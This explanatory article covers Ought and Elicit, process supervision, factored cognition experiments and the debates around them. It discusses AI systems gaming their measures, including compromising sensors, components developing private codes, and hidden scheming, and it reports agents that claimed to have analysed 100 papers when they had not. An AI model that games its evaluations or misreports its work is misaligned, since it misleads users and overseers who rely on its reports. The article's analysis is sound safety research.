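# Ought, Elicit and the attempt to make process-based AI commercially competitive

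## Process-based and outcome-based AI systems, and the organization Ought

Ought is a small non-profit AI laboratory from San Francisco that was active from 2017 until 2023, when most of its staff left to run its main product, Elicit, as a separate company. Elicit is a research assistant that searches the scientific literature and extracts answers from papers. Ought's staff wanted it to be useful to researchers, but they also hoped to show that an advanced AI system made of steps a person can understand and check could be competitive, meaning that users would choose it on its merits without considering safety. Ought explained in a public question-and-answer session in August 2022 that other developers would then copy the design out of self-interest.

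The plan was a response to the usual way of making AI systems, in which developers pick a measure of the final result and training changes the system's internals in whatever way improves that measure. Ought's staff expected that sufficiently capable systems would find ways to score well without doing the task well, and they thought checking a system's reasoning was safer than checking its results.

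### From MuZero to iron supplements

In an outcome-based system, training adjusts all the parts to improve a measure of the final result. A process-based system consists of steps that people can understand, and its developers judge each step by how well it performs its own task. In a 2022 essay, Ought described these as two ends of a spectrum.

MuZero, a program from the laboratory DeepMind, is at the outcome-based end of the spectrum. It plays Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) at expert level, although nobody gave it the rules or any human games. It has three neural networks. The representation network turns an observation of the game into an internal state. The dynamics network takes a state and a move and produces the next state. The prediction network uses a state to estimate how well the game will go and to produce a distribution over next moves. Training adjusts all three networks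 together, for reward and for consistency with one another, so the internal states need not match anything a chess player would recognize as a position, even though the dynamics network appears to model the game. Ought sees MuZero as just a few functions that, chained together, happen to be useful for predicting good moves.

Ought illustrates the process-based end of the spectrum with a person who wonders whether iron supplements would help or hurt her. She first specifies what kind of iron she means, what benefit she hopes for and how she will decide. Then she searches for papers. For each one she asks whether it addresses her question and studied people like her, whether it is a randomized controlled trial (an experiment that assigns treatments by chance) or a meta-analysis of such trials, and whether the risk of bias is low enough. She discards every paper that fails a test and combines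 the rest into an answer. If no paper passes, she relaxes the question and searches again. Ought admitted that this is "far from a great process", but her reason for trusting the answer is that each step has a purpose she can state and check separately. Engineers had a similar reason to expect the James Webb Space Telescope to work. They had no earlier James Webb telescopes to learn from, but they had a plan and modules that they understood.

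WebGPT, an OpenAI system from 2021 that answers questions by browsing the web through a text interface, falls between process-based and outcome-based systems. A fully process-based version would have separate models to write search queries, pick out relevant extracts and condense them, each trained on human demonstrations of its task or feedback on it. A fully outcome-based version would be a single network from question to answer. Ought described WebGPT as keeping the visible stages but learning whatever search strategy leads to highly rated final answers. That description slightly oversimplifies how WebGPT learned to search. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach et al., 2023), a later Ought paper, reports that the WebGPT recipe that worked best combined imitation of human behaviour with a filter that kept the attempts a reward model scored highest, so the search strategy was also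 partly learned from people.

Whether a system counts as process-based or outcome-based also depends on how closely one looks. Every neural network is outcome-based internally, because training adjusts its parameters to improve the performance of the whole network. Ought made a similar point about the researcher Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a collection of services, saying that the services have clear roles on a large scale but each is outcome-based within its role. A practical question about any "process-based" system is therefore how large its black-box components are.

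### What end-to-end training does to the parts

End-to-end training means adjusting every part of a system together, using one signal about the final result. For example, in a chain of three networks, *f* condenses a paper into notes, *g* turns the notes into a judgement of the paper's quality, and *h* turns that judgement into a recommendation. For a paper *x*, the recommendation is *h*(*g*(*f*(*x*))), and training computes one error, *L*, on that recommendation. The standard method calculates how much *L* would change if each number inside *f*, *g* and *h* changed slightly, then slightly adjusts all the numbers to lower *L*. For the numbers in *f*, this calculation runs backwards through *h* and *g*, so the adjustments depend on how those networks currently use the notes, and not on any separate measure of whether the notes are good.

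Now suppose *f* drifts into writing its notes in a private code while *g* drifts into decoding them. The recommendation comes out the same and so does *L*. More formally, take any reversible scrambling *s*. Put *s* after *f* and its inverse before *g*, and the two cancel:

*h*(*g*(*s*⁻¹(*s*(*f*(*x*))))) = *h*(*g*(*f*(*x*)))

Nothing in the training signal favours readable notes, so if a code carries extra information that lowers *L*, training will favour the code. A process-based developer would give *f* its own error, such as the distance between its notes and notes written by a careful person, and the code would make that error large.

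Ought thought developers had a strong incentive to train systems end to end, because adjusting all of a system's parts together can almost always improve it on any single metric. In its essay, Ought predicted that a developer who starts with meaningful parts and trains them this way will soon have parts that nobody can interpret in isolation. The scrambling argument shows only that nothing protects the meaning of the parts, not how quickly they would lose it in a given system or whether they would lose it at all.

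### Factored cognition

To check a task step by step, someone first has to divide it into steps that make sense separately. This is fairly easy for the iron question. The factored cognition hypothesis is that hard thinking in general can be divided this way, so that many short, mostly independent pieces of work add up to sophisticated reasoning.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* presents a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to work on a problem and 100 assistants to help. Each is as capable and motivated as you are and also has 15 minutes, but they work so fast that you see their answers immediately. Together they add 25 hours of thinking. If each assistant also has 100 assistants, the next layer adds 10,000 people and 2,500 hours, and more layers can be added in the same way. The question is which tasks this arrangement could do and which it couldn't.

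The tower has plenty of time but lacks context, because nobody in it spends more than fifteen minutes on anything or sees more than a fragment of the problem. On an ordinary team, everyone knows what the project is. In the strict version of factored cognition, a worker could solve a piece of a physics problem without knowing that the problem was about physics. Ought therefore treated factored cognition as a research question, asking under what conditions a group can do complex cognitive work when each member has minimal context. There may well be few such conditions if some insights come only to a person who has held the whole problem in mind for weeks.

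In the August 2022 session, Ought's staff gave an example of the factoring they had in mind for Elicit. The question "Was this a double-blind study?" splits into whether the participants were blind to their treatment and whether the researchers were. The part about participants splits into whether there was a placebo and whether participants knew which group they were in. Answering the placebo question involves finding the paragraphs that deal with placebos and then checking whether each one states that there was a placebo. For each check, a model reads one paragraph and returns a confidence level with the most relevant phrases, which a person can check in seconds.

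Literature review suits the process-based approach because methodologists have already written down many of the steps. Ought believed that the approach could extend to journalism, think-tank research and policy work, where the steps mostly haven't been written down. It also expected that AI systems would eventually break tasks into subtasks themselves, because doing so is itself a subtask.

### Three meanings of "process supervision"

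Ought's general term for its approach was process supervision, which means checking or rewarding the steps that lead to an answer as well as the answer itself. People use the phrase for at least three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

In composition, a program calls a language model many times on separate subtasks and combines the results. Step feedback trains the model on judgements of individual steps. Inspection concerns whether a user can see how the system reached an answer and catch a bad step.

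Reppert and colleagues found this ambiguity when they surveyed 35 works on process supervision, and they offered a taxonomy in an appendix. They define "process" as the explicit reasoning that a model performs to reach an answer. Processes vary in causality (how the steps connect and whether the model uses them), content (a step might bring in more of a long paper or call a search engine), designer (the developer, the user or the model may decide how the steps fit together) and purpose. A decomposition might be meant to raise accuracy, reflect ideal reasoning or make supervision easier, and one that serves one of these purposes may not serve the others.

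They use "supervision" to mean checking the outputs or behaviour of individual steps. Supervision varies in who does the checking, whether the checker knows the correct final answer, and what the checking is for. They list four goals: repairing the decomposition, catching errors while the system runs, deciding whether to trust an answer, and producing a signal to train the model. Only the last is step feedback. A user who reads the steps to decide whether to believe the result is doing inspection, which may leave the model unchanged.

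Causality is the dimension that people most often misunderstand. Reppert and colleagues point out that one cannot verify that a chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, was causally necessary for the answer, even though it looks like a process open to inspection. In a composition of model calls, one call can write the reasoning, and a separate call can receive that reasoning and no other information from which it could solve the task directly. The answer then has to depend on the written reasoning.

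Their survey includes methods that have some of these properties but not others. In STaR, a model writes chains of thought and its developers train it further on those that ended in a correct answer, so a reader can inspect the steps even though the training signal is an outcome. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on a model's steps with feedback on its final answers to mathematical word problems. Step feedback made the reasoning more correct and easier to interpret, but it required more human labelling. Later developers partly automated this feedback with process reward models, which score each step. Training a model this way does not require dividing its work into separate calls.

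The systems in Ought's 2023 paper were composed of calls to language models, which developers often train on outcomes. To repair the decomposition, the developers compared results with the correct answers, which were always available, and reworked whichever step had failed. Information about outcomes therefore shaped the system through a human who had to understand each change, a milder influence than end-to-end training. The setting was easier than the ones that worried Ought most, such as forecasts over decades, where there are no known answers to check against.

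Inspection by the user became more prominent once Elicit was a company. The theme of *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, Latent Space's interview with Elicit's founders, is that an AI product's interface should let people supervise an AI agent's process as well as its output. A company can offer such an interface however it trains the underlying models.

### The people and the organization

Andreas Stuhlmüller started Ought. According to Ought, he has a doctorate in cognitive science from MIT, was a postdoctoral researcher in Noah Goodman's laboratory at Stanford, and co-created WebPPL, a programming language for probabilistic machine learning. The founding date is slightly uncertain. Cause IQ's *Ought* gives 2016 as the year of formation, but the initial tax return, reproduced in Siviq's *Ought Inc*, covers a period starting on 12 September 2017. That return shows $118,275 in gifts and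 lists Stuhlmüller as president, working full time without pay.

Jungwon Byun came to Ought from the lending company Upstart, where she had been head of growth. Ought's October 2019 update announced her as chief operating officer. Although Ought already existed when she joined, 80,000 Hours' *Jungwon Byun* and the tax filings in ProPublica's *Ought Inc* describe her as a co-founder.

Much of the thinking came from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) who worked at OpenAI in Ought's early years. The tower of assistants is a version of his iterated amplification scheme, and Reppert and colleagues cite a 2016 essay of his among the origins of process supervision. He sat on Ought's board from the start and gave it money, including $900,000 of a $3.8 million round. His opinion also helped bring in other funders. Open Philanthropy's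 *Ought — General Support (2018)*, the page for a $525,000 grant, lists Christiano's excitement about the plan among the reasons for funding it, and he was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy at the time. The early backing for Ought is therefore not much independent evidence that its ideas were sound, since much of it traces back to Christiano himself.

Ought was a charity under US tax law and relied almost entirely on donations. By August 2022 it had 10 people, about half of them in the San Francisco Bay Area and the others in New York, Texas, Spain and the UK. In that month's session, the staff described a standing tension between doing what was most useful for Elicit's users, which might reveal nothing new about alignment, and producing impressive research results, which might be of no use to those users. One of them imagined that it would be harder to choose well between the two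 in a for-profit, which Elicit became about a year later.

### Timeline

- **September 2017:** Ought's first tax period begins.
- **May 2018:** Open Philanthropy awards its first grant to Ought.
- **2019:** Byun joins. Ought tests factored cognition with human participants and finishes its experiments on evaluating arguments at the end of the year.
- **2020:** Ought turns to Elicit, at first a tool for people who make forecasts.
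- **2021–2022:** Ought rebuilds Elicit around reviews of empirical literature.
- **January 2023:** Reppert and colleagues publish their tests of decomposition.
- **August 2023:** Owain Evans, a board member since the first filing, takes over from Stuhlmüller as Ought's chief executive.
- **September 2023:** Ought (2023) announces that it has sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Most of the staff move there.
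- **February 2025:** Ought closes a financial year in which it spent $43,510. It holds about $10.1 million in assets.
- **June 2026:** Stuhlmüller and Byun, now chief executive and chief operating officer of Elicit, discuss process supervision and inspectable reasoning in The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*.

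## Ought's experiments with human workers, 2018–2020

Factored cognition is a hypothesis about thinking in general, so Ought could test it on people while it waited for better language models. Each participant stood in for one call to a future model, seeing a small piece of a problem, working on it briefly and passing on the result. The models of the time were still far from able to do this themselves. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), a system built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, split factual questions into subquestions, looked those up on Google and got about 30% of the original questions right. On estimation problems, such as the number of cells in a frog, the model's steps matched human ones 15% of the time.

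### Programming in relay

From September to November 2018, volunteer programmers worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need some mathematical insight and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when someone computed an answer the website accepted.

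*Solving math problems by relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, reports that the 103 volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. In the longest chain, 41 players made real progress on one problem, but one wrong line of code remained at the end, probably because it was so hard to find in a ten-minute turn. Another problem had 13 attempts, and the final answer was off by a hundred-millionth. In one of the successes, players built quickly on each other's work and had the answer after three turns.

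The low success rate, four out of 40, may partly reflect how little work most of the problems got. In an interim count, Ought (2018) recorded 281 turns, or about seven turns (70 minutes) per problem. Goldhaber and Evans thought a single player would need 20 to 90 minutes for one of these problems and expected the relay to be substantially slower. Fifteen problems had fewer than five turns, and a lone programmer might well not have solved those in the same time.

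Ought also pointed out that some of the players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone with unlimited time, which made it hard to blame the failures on decomposition. Because they had made no rigorous comparison, Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient on Project Euler problems. When a reader asked what the experiment had taught him about factored cognition, Goldhaber replied that there wasn't much to conclude, since the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software could each have caused the failures.

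One player recalled sometimes opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and using the whole turn to read it. The player said the relay went best when someone earlier had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that could be done without understanding the rest of the problem. This was factored cognition on a small scale, but the relay didn't require players to divide the work this way. Every player could see the whole problem and all the notes, whereas the strict version of the hypothesis has workers see only their own piece.

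### From splitting tasks to splitting the checking

Ought's web app Mosaic enforced the strict version. A participant saw one question, could break it into subquestions for other people, and then answered it using their answers. By July 2018, Ought had run only informal tests with single users (Ought, 2018). That autumn it ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In nearly all of them, participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work.

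A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how many characters a participant could read and write. Ought called the sessions exploratory and said factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Stuhlmüller acknowledged that the early tests were small and that the participants already knew the research behind them. He planned longer experiments with paid contractors.

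In March 2019 Ought switched from having participants break down a task in order to do it to having them break down the job of judging someone else's answer. Ought thought this would often be easier, just as it is easier to check a completed Sudoku than to solve one. Decomposing even moderately interesting tasks had also required enormous trees of subquestions. And if experts could already produce good answers, there was no point in reproducing their work piece by piece. Ought included AI systems among those experts and said it would like to use ones trained end to end, provided that it could evaluate their output. It later argued, however, for keeping end-to-end training to a minimum.

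In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters of the critic's review, a small part of the whole. Two experts who could read the full review proposed different answers. One was honest and the other was trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question started a new round in which a different judge chose between the experts' two replies. Nobody could misquote the review, so judges could rely on quotations being accurate. By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week.

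Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played to win. Few did, and many of those were too closely fitted to the rules of the game or to music reviews. The trees also became unmanageably large again. In one extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer to the original question. Ought said that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. It decided to have its own staff devise the strategies and test them on much smaller trees.

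### Judging arguments one step at a time

The next experiment, which Ought (2020) published in January of that year, is the only one in the series with a clean quantitative result. A staff member read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The same person then argued for the claim using subclaims, each supported by short quotations. A second person added quotations meant to undermine each step.

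The judges never saw the review or the whole argument. Some judged how likely a subclaim was given the quotations, and others judged how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and the dataset holds 2,722 judgements. A claim passed only if every step in its argument passed.

Ought compared three versions of each argument. The first showed judges only the claim, the second added quotations, and the third had the full two layers, with subclaims between the claim and the quotations.

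| What judges could use | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The method looks cautious but useful here. It rejects more than half of the true claims but accepts hardly any false ones, and accepting false claims was the error Ought most wanted to avoid. However, the figures depend on how Ought combined the judges' estimates, which varied widely for the same step. Ought chose the best-performing rule for each version after seeing the data. For the two-layer arguments, that rule in effect passed a step if every judge gave it a probability of at least about 23%. Under a less extreme rule, which required the 25th percentile of the estimates to exceed 50%, precision (the share of accepted claims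 that were true) fell from 91% to 60%. Accuracy fell to 59%, when rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The first row of the table is another reason for caution, because the fitted rule scored 55% even when judges saw only the claim and had nothing to go on.

Ought concluded that this kind of evaluation can tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that it was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. Ought also couldn't tell whether two layers were better than one. This matters because the promise of factored cognition is that adding layers lets the same limited workers handle harder questions.

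Some mistakes arose because short quotations could not convey what the whole review made clear. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, but this was clear only from details scattered through the review, such as one character being a college graduate. True claims could fail for a similar reason, as when a whole paragraph of description made a film sound good although no single sentence said so.

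Ought listed several flaws in its design. The people who wrote the arguments knew the experiment's purpose and had instructions to pick claims that suited two-layer arguments. Some judges saw several steps of the same argument. Ought proposed larger trees, clearer instructions and rebuttals in the form of claims, and eventually wanted to reach five layers and cover whole collections of books.

### Why the experiments led to a product

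That follow-up didn't happen at Ought in this form. Ought had already ended the evaluation experiments, and it turned to Elicit instead.

In its August 2022 question-and-answer session, Ought said that a problem with its earlier approach was choosing the right task, which had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism or implementing it correctly. Staff had to decide whether people should factor their reasoning about essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, they couldn't tell whether the mechanism didn't work or whether a simpler task would have tested it more fairly. Even the positive findings seemed to depend on details of the task and seemed unlikely to hold up in real use. With a product, users' needs determine the task, so even a failure concerns work that someone wanted done.

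This is a good reason to build a product, but a company will naturally pick tasks that decompose well, such as literature review. Success there would show that factored cognition works for literature review, but it would be much weaker evidence about hard thinking in general, which the experiments with human workers were meant to test.

### Wentworth's critique and the replies

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought the answer was already obvious. In August 2022 he published an attack on "problem factorization", which he described as a deliberately one-sided rant that he did not endorse in every detail. His main target was the unlimited version of Christiano's tower of assistants, which he called an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that companies already try to split cognitive work among many people, and that anyone who has worked in one knows how badly this goes, even when everyone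 means well. In his view, coordination is scarce, and so are people who can define a task clearly enough for someone without the background to do it.

Wentworth used the relay as confirmation of his view. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless, that people kept repeating work, and that eventually one person would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. He said this basically matched the official account. The participant's description does match the low success rate, but Goldhaber and Evans also described chains in which players built on earlier work, and they declined to draw his general conclusion.

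Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that he had expected the relay to go badly and still thought factored cognition might work for AI. Before anyone played, he predicted that a problem that normally takes several hours would take more than fifty times as long in relay. He was more hopeful about 45-minute problems, though he guessed that one player might solve those alone. He thought AI systems differ from office workers in important ways. They needn't have private ambitions. Copies of one model can all follow an elaborate protocol once someone has worked it out, whereas an organization has to teach it to each employee. A tree of copies can also grow far larger than any human institution.

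Wentworth accepted the point about protocols, and said that if so much depended on them, testing them on humans should be a priority. He didn't accept the point about size, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, pointed out that economists attribute most of the inefficiency of organizations to their members wanting different things, so a tree of copies with one shared goal might avoid it. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who were broadly on the same side and still had plenty of coordination problems. A third commenter supported him with a story from a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating rules, until they put a price on each unit of infection risk and let everyone decide for themselves. Their goodwill had not removed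 the difficulty of knowing how much things burdened other people.

Wentworth's argument is strongest against the most ambitious use of factored cognition. If alignment as a whole depends on splitting up every problem, the plan fails if nobody can split one important subproblem. Elicit needed much less from decomposition. Ought gave no detailed rebuttal in its session that month, but one of its staff admitted worrying that they might "over-apply the decomposition hammer", and said the research was partly meant to find out where decomposition is useful.

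### How far the results carry over to language models

Some of what went wrong came from human limits that language models don't share. A player could spend a whole turn reading ten pages of notes, which a model can read in seconds. Most players needed several attempts to learn how to leave their work in good order for the next person, and many didn't play that many times. A developer can write the instructions for a model call once, run them on hundreds of cases and rewrite whatever failed. The participants also had to invent a decomposition as they went along, while product developers can design one in advance for a task they know well. In these respects, the participants worked under harder conditions than language models in a product would, so the relay's four successes in 40 are weak evidence against compositions of language models.

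The film reviews are more worrying. A model that sees only the words "kids" and "brats" can't tell that the characters are adults any better than a person can, because no amount of skill or speed makes up for the missing information. Someone has to pass on the right context, and it may be hard to know what that is without having read everything. A bug like the one that persisted through 41 players can also occur in any chain where each step builds on the last without checking it. Models might disagree with each other less than Ought's judges did, but copies of one model can share a mistake that asking several of them won't reveal.

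A second layer brought no clear improvement over the first, even though some judges in the two-layer version had slightly more text to read. This is probably the most relevant finding for the hypothesis. With about 50 short arguments, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain, but it was the only time in this work that Ought measured whether more decomposition helped. The experiments ended before anyone tried a third layer.

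## The 2022 argument for changing the field with a competitive product

By the spring of 2022 Ought had spent more than a year building a tool for reading scientific papers, and in April it explained how such a tool could make advanced AI safer. The main statement of this argument is *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, the essay that contrasts MuZero with the question about iron supplements. Stuhlmüller and Byun posted it on 5 April on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion about AI alignment takes place. A plan for the product followed three days later. On 12 April Ought summarized both in *Ought's theory of change*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do as much good as they can.

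Ought said that the essay contained almost no new ideas and credited any there were to Christiano and Uesato. It argued that process-based systems are more useful for tasks whose results nobody can measure, and that they are also safer in the long run. It also argued that whichever design becomes standard will be hard to replace, especially if it is the outcome-based one. Ought thought either could still become standard, and concluded that the push for process-based systems had to start immediately.

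### Tasks without measurable outcomes

Developers can train a system on outcomes only if they have data on those outcomes. Someone who wants to forecast a vaccine's effects over several decades can't wait for the results and then correct the model. Ought saw the same problem in government policy, long-term planning and alignment research. Developers can much more easily get data on whether people keep watching videos or whether a short conversation persuades them. If they rely on outcomes alone, AI will become good at persuasion sooner than at working out what a society should do about persuasive AI. Ought called this a question of differential capabilities, meaning which abilities advance first.

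One of its examples is an AI adviser for a business. An outcome-based adviser learns from the returns on past trades, product launches and hiring decisions, and recommends whatever tends to look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor with AI tools for examining them thoroughly. A compromise is to imitate the supervisor but let a black-box predictor of long-term returns choose between options that look equally good to the supervisor.

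The argument depends on factored cognition, which Ought's experiments with human workers had left unproven. A LessWrong commenter made the related objection that nobody has written down the right process for most tasks, and that a fixed process might limit what a model could come up with. The lack of outcomes is also a problem for process-based developers, because if nobody can check a thirty-year forecast, they can't tell whether a series of sensible-looking steps produces good forecasts.

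### Systems that game their measures

Ought's long-term reason was safety. Nobody knows how to write down an objective such as "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so developers use substitute measures, which can't fully distinguish what is good from what merely seems good. As systems become more capable, they put more effort into raising these measures. Ought expected that some system would eventually compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that were an easier way to raise the measure than doing the job. Ideally, a process-based system would have no overall score for its parts to optimize.

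In the August 2022 question-and-answer session, Ought called its approach "interpretability-by-construction". Developers would assemble a large system from small models they already understood, instead of training one large network and then searching inside it for what it had learned. Yonatan Cale, who asked many of the questions, worried that the small models might themselves be misaligned. He asked why, if limiting a model's size or working time made it safe, developers shouldn't apply the same limits to a whole AI system. Stuhlmüller replied that a smaller model is less likely to be scheming unnoticed. He added that a narrow task makes it easier to collect feedback on the kinds of input the model will receive in use, and to deliberately attack the model to find flaws.

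These are reasons to expect less risk from each part, and Stuhlmüller didn't promise more. He said Ought probably couldn't avoid end-to-end training entirely, since it is "ML's magic juice", but that even a marginal reduction would help. Cale also worried that a collection of sound parts could be extremely effective at carrying out an instruction in a way nobody wanted. Using small models and narrow tasks doesn't resolve that worry, because the problem would lie in how the parts work together.

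Someone can also accept the point about gaming without wanting systems built like Elicit. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, cited Ought's essay when he wrote about process-based supervision later in 2022, though he said he got the idea mainly from Christiano. *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, a 2023 analysis of his proposal, describes it as a modest attempt to avoid accidentally rewarding an AI for directly dangerous behaviour. It says Ought's version has different ingredients. Alignment researchers who were interested in supervising process were therefore not always interested in composition.

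In his June 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Stuhlmüller said that a few days earlier Elicit's staff had asked several research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When asked how many they had really analysed, models responded that they hadn't done all 100. Stuhlmüller blamed training that rewards reports for looking right to someone who doesn't check them. This is an anecdote from someone who sells an alternative, and it involved no loss of control. But it is the kind of failure the essay had predicted, in which a system skips the work and produces what earns a good evaluation.

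### Two attractors

Ought called both designs attractors, meaning that once people have settled on one it is hard to move away.

The incentive to train systems end to end pushes AI development towards supervising outcomes. End-to-end training blurs the boundaries between a system's parts, after which nobody can supervise them individually. Ought expected strong pressure to train most digital systems this way at some point, but thought the pressure would be weaker the better people became at building process-based systems.

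The pull towards process is less obvious, and Ought explained it with a story about an advanced system that regulates itself. One component proposes each change and gives reasons for it, and another checks the proposal for errors and weighs its pros and cons. Suppose the system answers medical questions, and the first component proposes adjusting the model that summarizes papers because users then give the final answers higher ratings. The second component rejects the change because the model would no longer have a job of its own, such as summarizing accurately, that anyone could check without looking at the ratings. The system has a standing rule that each part must have a clear role that makes sense apart from the overall goal, so it rejects any change that would blur those roles.

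Ought admitted that this makes the attraction of process look much narrower than the attraction of outcomes. The story covers only individual systems, so it doesn't explain why anyone would build the next system the same way. It also depends on a fairly clear distinction between parts with a clear role and parts without one, and Ought's own examples suggest that the distinction is often unclear. In one example, a search engine rates each result on sensible questions, such as whether the author is an expert, but weights the answers with a tiny neural network that developers fit to users' scores. It's hard to say whether this breaks the rule, and a series of similarly small changes could add up to a large one.

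### Why the push had to come in 2022

In Ought's view, process-based systems were still ahead in 2022, because most of the world's software used little machine learning. Where software did use it, the learned part usually had a small and fairly understandable job, such as ranking results inside a much larger program. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a fair count would include human brains, which seemed to the reader mostly outcome-based and hard to inspect. The bigger problem is that Ought's premise concerned the most powerful machine learning systems, and a count of ordinary software is weak evidence about those.

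Ought conceded that the history of machine learning itself was evidence against process-based systems. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, which end-to-end systems later replaced. By 2022 the structured systems performed much worse, and nobody knew how to make them competitive on standard benchmarks. Ought called this the bitter lesson, after the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that general methods using more computation tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. It added that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and that their researchers tended to prefer training on outcomes even where it worked worse.

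Ought nevertheless thought the contest was undecided, because impressive results from process feedback might change researchers' tastes and future laws might favour transparent systems, as some laws on algorithms already did. It also set a fairly low bar for success. It thought people would probably be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome-based optimization, when AI began to transform the world.

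The argument for pushing now depends mainly on outcome-based systems being harder to displace than process-based ones. If outcome-based systems become standard, they will be very hard to dislodge, so waiting is risky. But an early push is also less valuable, because process-based systems could lose their lead whenever a developer decided to train the parts together, and someone would have to keep defending it. Ought hoped that getting better at process would reduce the pressure to train them that way, but this helps only as long as process-based systems stay close to the best alternative.

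### The strategy in five links

None of this explains how a laboratory of about ten people could influence the whole field. Ought never wrote down its answer as a single argument, so the following is a reconstruction from the essay, the product plan and several forum comments.

1. **Composed systems can match end-to-end training on work that people want done.** In a forum comment from before the essay, an Ought co-founder (Stuhlmüller) called Elicit the organization's bet on composition. He wanted it to keep up with whatever end-to-end training could do at the time, or exceed it.
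2. **A product shows this in public.** James Brady, now Elicit's head of engineering, said in the August session that Ought wanted Elicit to be an "existence proof" of a better way to solve certain complex tasks.
3. **Other developers copy the design.** Brady hoped they would do so "because it's in their self-interest, not because it's safe".
4. **The know-how exists when outcome-based systems cause trouble.** Ought wrote in the essay's conclusion that early trouble would probably make the advantages of process clear, and that what mattered then was whether process-based systems were a realistic option.
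5. **Users with high stakes switch.** The same conclusion predicts that people will probably change over for the most important uses if the option is good enough.

To match end-to-end training, Ought had to make decomposition easy to set up as well as accurate. Ought's *The Plan for Elicit* (2022) describes adding a new step as labour-intensive. Staff had to work out what data they needed, write model answers, collect training examples from contractors, have contractors assess the results, and keep improving the instructions. Ought wanted to be able to type "categorize whether this study is a randomized controlled trial" and have a machine plan the work, criticize its own plan and carry it out. It said competing with end-to-end training would require "near-zero friction", so that the only limit on a new workflow was computing time.

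Ought planned for Elicit to become the best literature review assistant in 2022 and demonstrate complex reasoning through decomposition that year. It would automate many other research workflows in 2023, let users automate their own in 2024, and from 2025 help with any task that involved evidence, arguments, plans or decisions. In April 2022, after about seven months of work on literature review, Ought described its contribution to demonstrating a process-based design as "understandably small".

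Byun told Latent Space in 2024 that building a product is a more direct way to reach people than publishing research, which someone else must then put into a product. In a November 2022 post for software developers, Ought argued that focusing too much on research would at best show that process-based systems were theoretically interesting, without showing that anyone could use them.

The plan gave Elicit two measures of success. It should greatly increase the amount of good reasoning in the world, and it should be a scalable system made of steps that people understand. Ought called the two "fundamentally intertwined" because it was betting on process-based designs. In practice, Elicit could meet one without the other. Ought's staff said in the August session that the best solution to some product problems could be a larger model. If Elicit became popular for that reason, its popularity would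 not be evidence for or against decomposition. To learn whether decomposition was responsible, an outsider would need to compare Elicit with an end-to-end system that used equally good models.

It is also unclear what competitors would copy. A company can offer inspectable steps however it trains its models, so competitors acting out of self-interest might copy only the parts of the design that customers notice, which don't include the training method. Ought did release the Interactive Composition Explorer, a tool that helps developers build and inspect compositions, so anyone willing to imitate its approach could learn from the tool as well as the product.

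Brady's comment and the essay's conclusion describe different ways for process-based systems to win. Brady imagined developers adopting the design because it worked better, without anything going wrong first, which required Elicit to be at least as good as the best alternative. In the essay's conclusion, the switch comes after outcome-based systems have caused trouble, and process-based systems only have to be a realistic option by then. A hospital that has just had a serious accident, for example, might accept a slower or slightly less accurate system. Elicit could therefore fail as a commercial example and still produce know-how that someone would want later.

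However, the essay's own account of gaming makes it less certain that people would switch to process-based systems after an accident. A system that games its measure well produces results that look good. People would have to notice the trouble while it was still small and trace it to training on outcomes rather than to a careless user or a badly chosen measure. If they blamed the measure, they would probably choose a better one and train on outcomes again.

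### A product creates its own metric

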